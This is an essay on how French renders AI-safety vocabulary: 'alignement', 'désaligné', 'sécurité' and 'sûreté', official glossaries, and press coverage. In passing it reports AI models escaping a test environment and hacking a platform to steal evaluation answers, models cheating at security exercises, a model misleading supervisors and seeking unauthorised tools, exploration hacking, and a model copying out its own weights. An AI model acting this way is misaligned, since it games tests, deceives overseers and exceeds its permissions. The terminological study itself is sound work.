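# AI alignment in French: "alignement de l'IA", "sécurité" and "sûreté"

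## What "alignement de l'IA" means and how the term entered French

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, often because its designers could not specify everything they wanted and trained it on a simpler goal instead. For example, researchers once trained a program to race a simulated boat by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, because that earned more reward than finishing the race.

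French speakers call the field *alignement de l'IA*, "alignment of AI"; IA is short for *intelligence artificielle*. The phrase is a calque, an almost word-for-word copy of the English. It was easy to copy because English had originally borrowed "alignment" from French. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, and institutions disagree on whether to translate "safety" as *sécurité* or *sûreté*. French speakers have settled on the noun *alignement*, but the grammar around it and the word for misalignment still vary.

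### What the word already meant

An *alignement* is first of all a row, as in *les alignements de Carnac*, the prehistoric standing stones at Carnac, in Brittany. The public term bank of the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF), Quebec's language office, also defines some of the word's technical senses. In mechanical engineering, it means making the axes of two or more machine parts coincide. The entry gives the example of a pump and the machine that drives it. The fitter first makes the driving machine's axis parallel to the pump's, which serves as the reference, and then makes the two axes coincide. In word processing, *alignement* means placing lines of text against a reference position, generally the margin.

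These workshop senses suit AI rather well. In each, somebody adjusts one thing until it matches a fixed reference, and for AI the reference is what people want. But they make the job sound easier than it is, because a fitter can measure the axis of a pump, while much of the difficulty in AI alignment lies in stating what people want in the first place.

The word also has a political sense. *S'aligner sur* somebody means to fall in line with them, sometimes with a hint of servility, and the countries that stayed out of both Cold War blocs are *les pays non alignés*, "the non-aligned countries". A French reader who sees *une IA alignée*, "an aligned AI", without context may well wonder, reasonably, whose line it follows. English has the same political sense, so the French word is at most slightly more likely to be read this way.

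French definitions of alignment differ. Chatonsky's French-language essay *L'alignement du réalisme instrumental* defines it as pushing an AI to respond according to objectives that the human operator has fixed in advance. By that definition, an AI that faithfully helps a swindler is aligned. Dataconomy's *Alignement d'IA* (2025), an explainer on a technology news site, says systems should stay beneficial and controllable as well as aligned with human objectives, which presumably rules out the swindler's assistant.

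English usage has the same disagreement, which entered French with the term. *AI alignment*, an entry on the forum LessWrong that the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, sets the target as machine intelligences whose operation "produces good outcomes in the real world", and leaves "good" as a placeholder for ideas still under debate. The entry explains the choice of the English word by comparison with a rocket, which somebody has to point in a particular direction once it exists. The comparison works less well in French, where one would normally use *orienter* (to orient) or *guider* (to guide) for a rocket, and *aligner* is more likely to suggest a row or a party line.

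### The French forms and their grammar

In *alignement de l'IA*, the definite article *l'* presents AI as a single thing, a technology or a field, much like "nuclear power" in "the safety of nuclear power". A common alternative is *alignement des IA*, "alignment of AIs", which presents AIs as separate systems that could be counted and aligned one by one. The article is plural, but *IA* takes no *s* because French abbreviations don't change in the plural. French Wikipedia uses the plural form, written out in full, as the title of its article, *Alignement des intelligences artificielles*. Both forms name the same field. If they differ in connotation, the plural slightly more strongly suggests many distinct agents, each with its own goals, while the singular suggests a policy question about a technology.

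Dataconomy's title uses a third pattern, *alignement d'IA*, with no article. The phrase is grammatical, since French forms compound labels this way (*un système d'IA* is "an AI system"), but as the name of a research field it reads as if it were carried over from English. The page's first heading uses *l'alignement de l'IA* instead.

The article matters again in *le problème de l'alignement*, "the alignment problem". This phrase names the particular problem that researchers write books about, whereas *un problème d'alignement*, with no article before *alignement*, can be any alignment trouble, including with a car's wheels or a crooked column of figures. English makes the same distinction with only "the" and "an".

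French writers differ on which preposition to use with *aligner*. The established construction is *aligner sur*, literally "to align on", which Dataconomy's page uses in *alignés sur les objectifs humains*. Chatonsky writes *alignée avec*, which mirrors the English "aligned with". *Sur* is more exact because it implies that one side stays fixed and the other adjusts. *Avec* doesn't specify which side adjusts, so it loses a little of the idea that the machine should follow people, though few readers will be confused by it.

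The usual French adjective for "misaligned" is *désaligné*, and the noun for "misalignment" is *désalignement*. The English prefix "mis-" means "wrongly", as in "misspelled", whereas *dés-* most often means that something has been undone, as in *désarmé* ("disarmed"). Taken literally, *une IA désalignée* might therefore be an AI that was once aligned and no longer is, but researchers also use "misaligned" for systems that never had the right goals. *Dés-* can also mark a simple contrary, as in *désagréable* ("unpleasant"), so *désaligné* can carry this broader meaning, which readers of AI texts will soon learn.

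A translator could avoid the issue with *mal aligné*, "badly aligned", which is closer to the sense of "mis-". But people also use it to describe a crooked picture, it suggests a small error that is easy to fix, and it has no convenient noun form. *Non aligné* would be worse because it recalls the non-aligned countries of the Cold War. *Désaligné* has the advantage of looking like a technical term, and it gives a matching set: *aligner*, *alignement*, *désaligné*, *désalignement*.

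### From "control" to "alignment" in translation

The idea of alignment is older than the term. In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that anyone who gives a machine a purpose should be sure it is the purpose they really want. Chatonsky quotes the warning in French as an early statement of the alignment problem, although it does not contain the term.

The French version shifts the meaning slightly. Wiener wrote of a "mechanical agency" with whose operation "we cannot interfere effectively". In French this becomes *un agent mécanique qu'on ne peut pas contrôler efficacement*, "a mechanical agent that one cannot control effectively". To a present-day reader, "agent" sounds like a piece of AI software. "Control" is also broader than "interfere", which means stepping in to stop or correct a process under way.

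"Control" was also the main term in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom that introduced many general readers to the subject. Dunod published Françoise Parot's French translation under the same title in 2017. Bostrom's "control problem" is how people who build a machine far more intelligent than themselves can keep it from acting against their interests. He divides the answers into two approaches, limiting what the machine can do and shaping its goals. "Alignment" now refers mainly to the second approach.

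The literal French translation of "control problem", *problème du contrôle*, is less transparent than *alignement*. The older meaning of *contrôle*, still in everyday use, is checking. *Le contrôle des passeports* is passport inspection, and a schoolchild's *contrôle* is a test. The word has also long had the English sense of command, so *problème du contrôle* is not a mistranslation. But a reader new to the subject could think it refers to auditing AI systems, which is a separate topic.

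The English vocabulary was changing while Bostrom's book was new. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares trace the term "alignment problem" to *Corrigibility*, a paper Soares co-wrote in 2014. In 2020 the American writer Brian Christian used *The Alignment Problem* as the title of a book for a general audience. French writers who took up the subject after that had an English term to copy and a French noun with nearly the same spelling, so they didn't have to choose a translation, as translators did for "control". That probably explains why *alignement* met so little competition.

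### The Canadian alignment fund's call for proposals

The field's other terms have entered French less smoothly, as an official Canadian text shows. In August 2025 the Canadian research organisation CIFAR issued a French call for research proposals, the *Fonds d'alignement* ("Alignment Fund"). It offers money for projects that reduce the risks arising from *systèmes d'IA désalignés*, "misaligned AI systems". CIFAR asks applicants how people can prevent AI systems from taking, or trying to take, actions that endanger collective security, and how they can design systems that do not try in the first place. The second question explains *désaligné* well for a newcomer, because it locates the fault in what the system tries to do.

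This text uses *alignement* without *de l'IA*, both in its title and in phrases such as *la recherche sur l'alignement* ("alignment research") and *un alignement hautement fiable* ("highly reliable alignment"). It calls for specialists in eleven areas, from cryptography to cognitive science, and by the second paragraph it uses the noun alone as the name of a field.

Many of the call's technical phrases render terms from English research papers that it cites, so they can be set against the originals.

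| French phrase in the call | Word for word | English term |
|---|---|---|
| *systèmes d'IA désalignés* | "disaligned" AI systems | misaligned AI systems |
| *sécurité de l'IA par le débat* | safety of AI by debate | AI safety via debate |
| *surveillance évolutive* | evolving, or scalable, surveillance | scalable oversight |
| *arguments obscurcis* | darkened arguments | obfuscated arguments |
| *chaîne de résolution* | chain of solving | chain of thought |
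| *bidouillage exploratoire* | exploratory tinkering | exploration hacking |

*Surveillance évolutive* is the hardest of these terms for an outsider. It translates "scalable oversight", which means rewarding an AI system correctly even when its behaviour has become too complex for people to judge well. In one proposed method, debate, two AI agents argue against each other and a human decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. *Évolutif* is a normal word for "scalable" in French computing, but in general French it suggests something that changes over time, so a lay reader could easily picture a surveillance programme that keeps growing. The call also uses *surveillance* for monitoring, such as watching a model's output for hidden messages, so the same French noun covers two research ideas that English separates.

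*Bidouillage exploratoire* has a different weakness. Exploration hacking, as the call describes it, happens when a player in a debate withholds its best answer so that training will not reinforce it. *Bidouillage* suggests a hobbyist's tinkering and doesn't convey this strategic behaviour.

Compared with these, the translators seem to have had no trouble with *alignement* and *désaligné*. They translated "safety" less consistently, pairing *sûreté* with *sécurité* in the opening sentence but using *sécurité* alone in the phrase about debate.

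### The official word lists

France has a state procedure for giving French names to new things. Groups of experts propose terms and definitions, a commission under the prime minister adopts them, and the *Journal officiel*, the government gazette, publishes them. Civil servants must then use the published term in place of its foreign equivalent. In 2024 the procedure produced 19 lists of terms and recommendations. An official report on Vie publique, a French government information site, lists AI among the subjects that regained prominence that year.

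*50 termes clés de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), "50 key terms of artificial intelligence", a brochure from the Commission d'enrichissement de la langue française, has no entry for alignment. It lists the commission's AI terms with the date on which the gazette published each one. The oldest date from 1998 and 2000, but more than half are from the 2020s, and the term for self-supervised learning was still awaiting publication when the brochure came out.

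The commission's purpose cannot fully explain the gap. It exists largely to replace English words, and *alignement* already looks French, but *apprentissage par renforcement*, "reinforcement learning", is just as literal a copy and has had an entry since 2018. In that entry's definition, an outside program scores the algorithm's successive results, favourably or unfavourably, until the algorithm reaches *un objectif préalablement fixé*, "an objective fixed beforehand". The boat-race program fits that description, but the definition does not address whether the objective was the one people had in mind, which is the alignment question.

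Quebec's list is larger and newer. On 7 May 2026 the OQLF released *L'intelligence artificielle en évolution: les termes de l'IA* ("Artificial intelligence in evolution: the terms of AI"), which covers more than 200 concepts, according to Université Laval's *Nommer l'IA en français pour mieux la comprendre, l'encadrer et innover* (2026). An earlier vocabulary from the office had 85 entries, according to OQLF's *Innovant et actuel un nouveau vocabulaire de l'intelligence artificielle*. Specialists from several institutions, including the Montreal research institute Mila, contributed to the new list. Jean-François Lalonde, a Laval professor who took part, argues that people need French names for these concepts to question them and legislate on them, and that the French vocabulary falls behind without constant updating.

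Several of the new entries name things that alignment researchers study. A Sherbrooke professor who blogs as tdhock has published 27 favourites from the list. They include *complaisance de l'intelligence artificielle* for "AI sycophancy", some chatbots' habit of telling users what they want to hear, and *débridage* for "jailbreaking", getting a system to ignore its safeguards. Both are better than calques. *Complaisance* is an old word for eagerness to please, and *débrider* means to take the bridle off a horse or the speed limiter off a moped. *Alignement* is not in tdhock's selection or among the three terms Lalonde singles out for the public, but these cover only a small part of the list.

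The official bodies do not always use the same terms as each other, or as other official writing. For "deepfake", the French commission recommends *infox vidéo* or *vidéotox*, while Quebec uses *hypertrucage*. For "chain of thought", the Quebec office uses *chaîne de pensée*, while CIFAR's call, written in Canada a few months earlier, uses *chaîne de résolution*.

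## How CeSIA and the French press explain alignment

Some people who write in French about the dangers of AI use *alignement* as the ordinary name of a technical field. Others prefer plainer words, at least in public, such as *risques* ("risks"), *perte de contrôle* ("loss of control") and *lignes rouges* ("red lines"). A writer could also object to the word itself, for instance because it leaves open whose values count. The same person can do more than one of these, depending on the audience.

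The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) writes mostly for officials and the public, and tends to choose plainer words than the Canadian funder CIFAR, which was writing for researchers when it put *alignement* in the name of its fund.

### CeSIA's courses and campaigns

CeSIA started in Paris in March 2024. Its director and co-founder, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, has taught the Turing Seminar, a course on the safety of general-purpose AI, since 2022. Students take it at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of France's most selective institutions. CeSIA's launch post described it as the only accredited university course of its kind in France. The lectures are in French and are available on YouTube.

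Segerie also founded ML4Good, a ten-day training camp in technical AI safety. Organisers had run it about a dozen times when CeSIA launched, and more than twenty times by 2026, according to Segerie's CV. More than 1,000 students have used CeSIA's textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. Nearly all these projects have English names, so a French student who learns through them probably picks up much of the field's vocabulary in English.

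CeSIA has to run its public campaign in French. By the time of the launch post, it had advised, worked with or given interviews to nine French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos had passed three million views in a month. Segerie now puts the number of views at four million. CeSIA estimated that the video had reached almost 10% of France's YouTube users, but that counts every view as a different person in France, so the true share is probably lower.

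CeSIA also published an op-ed in French with the support of Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks. The launch post gives the op-ed's title in English as "It is urgent to define red lines that must not be crossed". Red lines have since become CeSIA's main theme. It coordinated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in French the *Appel mondial pour des lignes rouges sur l'IA*, which the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa launched at the UN General Assembly. Twelve Nobel laureates signed the call, according to CeSIA's recruitment notice of May 2026. *Ligne rouge* is the same everyday metaphor in French as in English, so readers can understand it without explanation.

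The launch post explains this plainness. CeSIA generally presents AI risks through failures already demonstrated and avoids "theoretical stuff like the orthogonality thesis", the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If the thesis is true, a system may become far more capable without its goals getting any better.

This affects the vocabulary because the thesis is a common first step in the case for alignment research. If intelligence brought good goals with it, there would be much less need to align AI. A speaker who leaves the thesis out has less use for *alignement*, since the audience has not been introduced to the problem it refers to. The speaker describes incidents instead, and these need only ordinary verbs.

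*Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), a CeSIA newsletter from July 2026, describes two cases that alignment researchers would count as possible signs of misalignment, but it never uses the word *alignement*. The English version below the French text does not use "alignment" either. The newsletter reports that two OpenAI models *s'étaient échappés* ("had escaped") from a test environment, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. It also reports that British government testers found that every leading model they tried had attempted to *tricher* ("cheat") in cybersecurity exercises, without always admitting it.

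The main article in that issue is about aviation. European rules for large aircraft run to 1,389 pages and require that any failure capable of destroying the plane have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. CeSIA objects that AI companies assess their own models against thresholds of "acceptable risk" that they set themselves. The comparison uses words like *risques* and *normes* ("standards"), and a reader can follow it without any view on what goals a machine might have. Two other CeSIA newsletters, *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* and *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, give the centre's purpose as *la prévention des risques majeurs liés à l'IA*, "the prevention of major risks linked to AI".

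Plain words suit a campaign for regulation, because a law can more easily forbid an act than a wrong goal. They also suit opinion polls, because people can answer a question about the pace of AI development without having heard of alignment. In an OpinionWay poll for CeSIA, only 8% of the French wanted AI to develop faster, and 42% favoured a pause or a marked slowdown.

The OpenAI models broke out to get the answers to a test, but *échappés* ("escaped") suggests prisoners who wanted to be free. What the models did is closer to the boat-race program that circled for points than to a prison break, and "alignment" describes the cause better than "escape" does.

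CeSIA's examples in *Lignes rouges* include autonomous cyberweapons, help in developing weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems getting round human control. Only the last is clearly about alignment, because a perfectly obedient system could cross the other two red lines if somebody told it to.

Segerie's own circle still uses the word *alignment*. ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?*, the English abstract of a seminar talk by Segerie, refers to "urgent questions about control and alignment".

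### How seven outlets reported one cancelled model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of AI safety, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 in two areas of alignment. It more often misled its supervisors by leaving out things it had or had not done, and it more often looked for tools and services without permission. Because OpenAI gave alignment as its reason, journalists had to decide how to handle the word.

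The comparison below uses a small sample that includes no French national daily. Three of the seven outlets ran text from the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) under their own headlines, so they are not independent sources. The three articles are Noovo Info's *OpenAI renonce à lancer une nouvelle IA, jugée insuffisamment contrôlée* (2026), from Quebec, and two from Switzerland, Blick's *OpenAI renonce à lancer une IA aux comportements déviants* (2026) and La Télé's *OpenAI renonce au lancement de GPT-6.1 Astra, jugé trop risqué* (2026).

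The other four are French sites. Le Monde Informatique, which is for IT professionals, published *OpenAI renonce à lancer son modèle GPT-6.1 Astra*. Begeek, which has a more general technology audience, published *GPT-6.1 Astra ne respecte pas les standards de sécurité d’OpenAI* (2026). Developpez, a site for programmers, ran *OpenAI reporte la sortie de GPT-6.1 Astra*. Yaktu, a news digest, covered the story twice, first in *OpenAI suspend la publication de GPT-6.1 Astra après des tests de sécurité* (2026) and a day later in *OpenAI annule le lancement de GPT-6.1 Astra après des tests d’alignement insuffisants* (2026).

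| Outlet | Reason in the headline | *Alignement* in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Noovo Info (AFP) | "insufficiently controlled" | yes, with a definition |
| Blick (AFP) | "deviant behaviour" | yes, with AFP's definition |
| La Télé (AFP) | "too risky" | yes, with AFP's definition |
| Le Monde Informatique | none | yes, with its own definition |
| Begeek | "safety standards" | yes, no definition |
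| Developpez | "safety incidents" | yes, no definition in the summary |
| Yaktu, 29 September | "safety tests" | not in the opening |
| Yaktu, 30 September | "alignment tests" | yes, with two examples |

Only one of the eight headlines contains *alignement*, and readers could misunderstand it. *Après des tests d'alignement insuffisants* could mean that the tests were inadequate, but Yaktu means that the model did badly in them. None of the outlets puts *alignement* in quotation marks in a headline, summary or opening paragraph, although Developpez puts them around *kill switch* and *trompeur* ("deceptive") in its headline. These editors therefore seem to accept *alignement* as a normal word, but not as one that will attract readers.

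AFP defines *alignement* as *conformité aux instructions données par ses développeurs*, "conformity to the instructions given by its developers". The version in Noovo Info also explains the model's "laziness" and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), so the agency evidently considers *alignement* jargon. Its definition fits this event well enough but is too narrow in general, because instructions seldom contain everything that people intend.

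Le Monde Informatique improves on this by including limits as well as instructions, but it calls alignment a *capacité* ("ability") to respect them, which makes it sound like a skill. A model might be able to respect a limit and still not do so, which is more worrying than being unable to. According to Yaktu's first report, GPT-6.1 Astra tried to use outside tools although it knew this was unsafe, and more ability would not obviously have helped.

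Begeek assumes that readers know the term, but seems less sure what it means. Its summary lists deception, alignment and unauthorised access as three separate problems, whereas in Jain's account deception and unauthorised access were the alignment problems. For "misalignment", Begeek writes *mauvais alignement* ("bad alignment") rather than *désalignement*. It also says that Jain is leaving (*quitte*) safety training at OpenAI, which looks like a misreading of "leads" as "leaves". If so, the writer was working from English, and *mauvais alignement* may be an improvised translation.

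The AFP outlets' headlines and subheadings are livelier than the articles' text. La Télé adds that the model *sort trop souvent des clous*, "too often steps outside the studs", an idiom referring to the metal studs that once marked pedestrian crossings. Blick uses *déviants*, a harsher word with a hint of moral judgement. Its summary also attributes cyberattacks during testing to GPT-6.1 Astra, although the article attributes them to the earlier GPT-6.

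*Aligner l’IA avec les valeurs humaines* ("Aligning AI with human values"; Jeanneau, 2025), published in February 2025 by Café pédagogique, a news site for teachers, cited French Wikipedia's article on alignment. The same year, Dataconomy devoted a whole article to defining the term. In September 2026, Begeek used it without a definition. This is consistent with the term becoming more familiar, but the three publications have different readers, and AFP still defined it.

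### What Parliament's science office heard

Opecst, the French Parliament's science office, is made up of members of both chambers who study technical questions. In November 2024 it adopted *ChatGPT, et après ?* ("ChatGPT, and then what?"), a report on AI by the rapporteurs Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin. The report opens with a line from 1946 in which the novelist Georges Bernanos complains that progress now means a more efficient use of *matériel humain*, "human material". Bernanos feared that people would have to fit the machines, which is roughly the reverse of the alignment problem.

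The office returned to AI at a public hearing on 2 April 2026, recorded in Opecst's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026). Several researchers raised issues close to alignment in their opening statements without using the word. Raja Chatila, an emeritus professor who sits on the office's scientific council, asked whether *contrôle humain* ("human control") would always be possible. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria, the national computer science institute, said that AI agents raised questions of cybersecurity, *perte de contrôle* ("loss of control") and regulation.

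Gerbeau also used *IA de confiance*, "trustworthy AI", and said that people had talked about it for years while the guarantees that come with AI models remained underdeveloped. Laurent Simon, who holds a university chair in trustworthy AI at Bordeaux, trusts only what has been proved. He wants formal proofs for programs that AI writes, because ordinary testing may not be enough. He warned that such programs, like those of beginning computing students, may be written only to pass the tests.

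An alignment researcher would recognise that as the boat-race problem. Alignment research tries to give the system the right goal, but Simon would instead check each result so thoroughly that the goal matters less. *Confiance* also involves the person who relies on the machine. In Simon's account, whoever acts on an AI's recommendation takes responsibility for it and so needs enough information to weigh it. Simon conceded that many tasks, including political decisions, are poorly suited to formal methods, and for those a proof cannot replace good goals.

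### Whose instructions, whose values?

The French verb *aligner* normally needs *sur* and a target, but the noun *alignement* can stand alone, leaving readers to work out what an AI is aligned with. AFP describes alignment with the developers and Le Monde Informatique with the designers, while Jeanneau's title refers to human values. An AI that obeyed a dishonest developer would be aligned by AFP's definition but probably not by Jeanneau's.

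The phrase "human values" also leaves largely open which values an AI should follow, since people disagree about them. The officials who design a social credit system, in which a state scores its citizens' conduct, have human values too. Jeanneau's references include an article on such systems.

This is the best reason to object to the word, but these writers do not make that objection. Jeanneau uses the idea approvingly. Chatonsky's essay has the human operator set the goals, which at least makes clear who decides. Ifri (2024), a study from a French institute of international relations, instead criticises strategies it finds in debates about AI, including diverting regulators' attention towards long-term risks. That criticism could apply to *perte de contrôle* at least as much as to *alignement*. It is therefore unclear how many French-speaking critics would reject the word itself.

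Technical users can fairly reply that they can study how to make a system follow a goal before anybody has agreed on the goal. The LessWrong entry on alignment leaves "good" undefined for much the same reason. This reply is weaker when the word appears in the news, where *aligné* can sound like a guarantee of good behaviour. OpenAI wrote the instructions for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. CeSIA objects to the same concentration of power when it complains that AI companies evaluate themselves, though it doesn't mention alignment.

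## "Sécurité" or "sûreté": two ways to translate "AI safety"

In English, "safety" usually means protection against accidents, and "security" means protection against people who intend harm. French also has two nouns, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but either word can have either meaning. Both come from the Latin *securitas*. *Sûreté* is the older form and evolved through centuries of everyday speech, while scholars later borrowed *sécurité* directly from Latin. Their meanings have overlapped ever since, and a translator can defend either one for "AI safety".

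### The case for *sécurité*

Most French speakers would think of *sécurité* first. A seat belt is *une ceinture de sécurité*, road safety is *la sécurité routière*, and "safely" is *en toute sécurité*. Someone who has never thought about the dangers of AI can still roughly understand *la sécurité de l'IA*.

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) uses *sécurité* in its name. In a footnote to its launch post, CeSIA says that "safety" usually becomes *sécurité* in French and "security" becomes *sûreté*. Canada's federal AI safety institute also uses *sécurité* in its official French name, *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*.

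CeSIA's rule works for "safety", but it is weaker for "security" and fails in computing, the field closest to AI. National security is *sécurité nationale*, computer security is *sécurité informatique*, and cybersecurity is *cybersécurité*, not *cybersûreté*. Four footnotes after stating the rule, CeSIA itself mentions ANSSI, which it describes as France's national cybersecurity agency. The agency's full name is *Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information*, where *sécurité* means "security".

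### The case for *sûreté*

Computing already uses *sécurité* for protection against attackers, so *sûreté* is available to translate "safety". The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, writes *Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA* for "AI safety institutes". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can meet their legal duties, has a "Safety and Security" chapter, and French descriptions of it use *sûreté et sécurité*.

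The adjectives are another reason to choose *sûreté*. "Safe AI" is *une IA sûre*, and *sûre* is the adjective related to *sûreté*. Of the adjectives related to *sécurité*, *sécurisé* means "secured", as in a secured payment page, and *sécuritaire* describes law-and-order politics in France, although Quebecers use it for "safe". A writer who chooses *sécurité* for the noun will probably still need *sûr* for the adjective.

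*Sûreté* is less common in everyday speech and can suggest the police. *La Sûreté* was once the name of France's detective force, and the *Sûreté du Québec* is still Quebec's provincial police. The word also lacks a convenient adverb, because *sûrement* now mostly means "very probably".

### Reactors, airports and computers

French industries needed to separate accidents from attacks long before AI companies did, and they divided the two nouns in different ways.

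In the French environment code, *sûreté nucléaire* means the technical and organisational measures that prevent accidents at nuclear installations or limit their effects. The regulator is accordingly called the *Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection*. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses *sécurité* for protection against theft and sabotage. French law, however, uses *sécurité nucléaire* more broadly, to cover *sûreté*, radiation protection, the prevention of malicious acts and emergency response.

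Aviation does the reverse. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is the *Agence de l'Union européenne pour la sécurité aérienne*, and *sûreté* covers hijackings and bombs. At a French airport, an *agent de sûreté* searches the bags, and on board, the cabin crew demonstrate the *consignes de sécurité* ("safety instructions"). CeSIA's rule is the same as aviation's, which fits its campaign, since it presents aircraft certification as an example for AI.

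Engineers who study dependable computer systems avoid the problem by calling safety *sécurité-innocuité* and security *sécurité-confidentialité*. *Innocuité* means "harmlessness" and is also the usual word for the safety of a medicine. But their name for the whole field, "dependability", is *sûreté de fonctionnement*, so they use *sûreté* as the broader term.

| Who | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
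| International Atomic Energy Agency | *sûreté* | *sécurité* |
| Aviation | *sécurité* | *sûreté* |
| Dependability engineers | *sécurité-innocuité* | *sécurité-confidentialité* |
| CeSIA's footnote | *sécurité* | *sûreté* |
| EU code of practice, in French | *sûreté* | *sécurité* |

The engineers' compounds are the only pair in the table that a reader can't mix up, but they are long and ugly. *Confidentialité* is also too narrow, because an intruder who alters an AI model without reading any private data has breached its security but not its confidentiality.

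### One report, two titles

The international AI safety report changed its French word for "safety" between editions. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, in England, commissioned the report, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its first French summary, *Note de synthèse*, came out with the interim edition in May 2024. It calls the project the *rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée*, "international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI". It also uses *garantie de sécurité* for "safety guarantee" and *cybersécurité* for "cybersecurity".

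The first full edition followed in January 2025. Its French title is *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera et al., 2025). The subtitle also uses *sûreté*, but the header on the same page still has the old title with *sécurité*, presumably because nobody updated it when the title changed.

The body of the January edition's French text uses *sûreté* where "safety" is a technical term, as in the *preuves de sûreté* ("evidence of safety") that some risk-management frameworks require from developers before they release a model. It uses *sécurité* for "public safety" (*la sécurité publique*) and for enjoying the benefits of AI *en toute sécurité* ("safely"), a set phrase for which *en toute sûreté* would sound odd. The list of contributors leaves "AI Safety Institute" in English, although it translates the names of several other British bodies, including the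 Alan Turing Institute.

The change may come from a new translator or glossary rather than a debate about principle, since the two French texts differ in other ways too. The 2024 summary leaves "scaling", the practice of training models with ever more resources, in English, while the 2025 edition translates it as *mise à l'échelle*. Using *sûreté* for "safety" also had a practical advantage, because it left *sécurité* free for "security". In a note on OpenAI's o3 model, Bengio refers to its implications *en matière de sûreté et de sécurité*, "for safety and security". Under CeSIA's rule, "security" would have to be *sûreté* there, which would be inconsistent with *cybersécurité* a few pages later in the same report.

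The French version of Bengio's website lists Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) under its English title, with an English summary, so the entry doesn't help decide between "sécurité" and "sûreté".

### Translating "AI safety and security"

"AI safety and security" becomes *la sécurité et la sûreté de l'IA* under CeSIA's rule and *la sûreté et la sécurité de l'IA* under the EU code's convention. A French reader will probably see the same phrase with the nouns in a different order, which does no harm as long as the nouns appear together.

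A text that uses only one of the two words can be ambiguous. Suppose an AI company tells a regulator that its model has had *un incident de sûreté*. Under CeSIA's rule, this means an attack, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model). Under the EU code's convention, it means a safety failure, such as the model recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. An official who assumes the wrong convention may ask the company to fix the wrong problem, for example by retraining the model when its weights have been stolen, or by changing passwords when the model is giving patients bad advice.

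METR's *Exemple de Cadre de Sécurité et de Sûreté* shows how easily this can happen. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, based this template for an AI company's risk policy mainly on the third draft of the EU code. A large language model translated it into French, and METR warns that the translation may contain errors. The title keeps the English order of "safety and security", so it follows CeSIA's rule. The template also calls the EU chapter *Sécurité et Sûreté*, the reverse of the usual French description.

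The rest of the translation doesn't follow that rule. The summary of METR's template lists safety measures alongside security measures. The safety measures include filtering dangerous material out of the training data and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. The security measures include encrypting the weights and limiting which employees can access them. The translation uses *de sécurité* for both groups, and *sûreté* appears in the summary only when paired with *sécurité*.

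A reader who infers from the title that *sécurité* means "safety" will therefore misread the later section headed *Mesures de sécurité*, which covers passwords, intruders and software updates.

In one passage, *sécurité* appears twice, probably with two meanings. Before a company uses a model that can automate much of AI research, it should prepare a *dossier de sécurité (basé sur une sécurité, un contrôle et un alignement améliorés)*. A *dossier de sécurité* is a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to use, and this one is to be based on improved *sécurité*, control and alignment. The second *sécurité* is probably "security", because an argument for safety based on improved safety would be circular. French readers have no other clue to the difference.

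Elsewhere in the template, an AI system attacks a power grid and gets past its *systèmes de sécurité*. The phrase could plausibly mean the devices that protect equipment from overload or the defences that keep hackers out, and an engineer would respond differently to each reading.

Even a consistent translator would face some hard cases, because AI risks do not divide neatly into accidents and attacks. The *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* lists malicious use, such as fraud or help with biological weapons, as its first category of risk, whereas a nuclear engineer would not expect to find sabotage under *sûreté*. AI researchers commonly count an attack made with a model as a safety problem and an attack on a model as a security problem. In one of METR's scenarios, a model finds a weakness in the computers that host it and copies out its own weights. This is both a safety failure,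 because the model acted against its developers' wishes, and a security breach, because the weights have leaked.

### How the press reported OpenAI's firings

A dispute reported in October 2026 involved both safety and security. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, which is a matter of security. The researchers replied that they had acted within their duties and accused the company of punishing them for putting safety first. Chan (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, could keep the two ideas apart by writing "safety".

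French journalists chose *sécurité*, with varying precision. Noovo Info and Blick ran the same AFP dispatch under different headlines, *Licenciés par OpenAI, trois chercheurs l'appellent à ne pas créer d'IA au raisonnement illisible* (2026) and *Licenciés par OpenAI, ils dénoncent les risques de l'IA* (2026). The dispatch calls the three fired researchers *spécialistes en sécurité de l'IA*, "specialists in AI safety", which is about as clear as *sécurité* can be. The subheading of 24matins' *Chez OpenAI, la sécurité de l'IA au cœur d'une nouvelle controverse* (2026) shortens this to *ex-chercheurs sécurité*, but the headline already specifies *de l'IA*.

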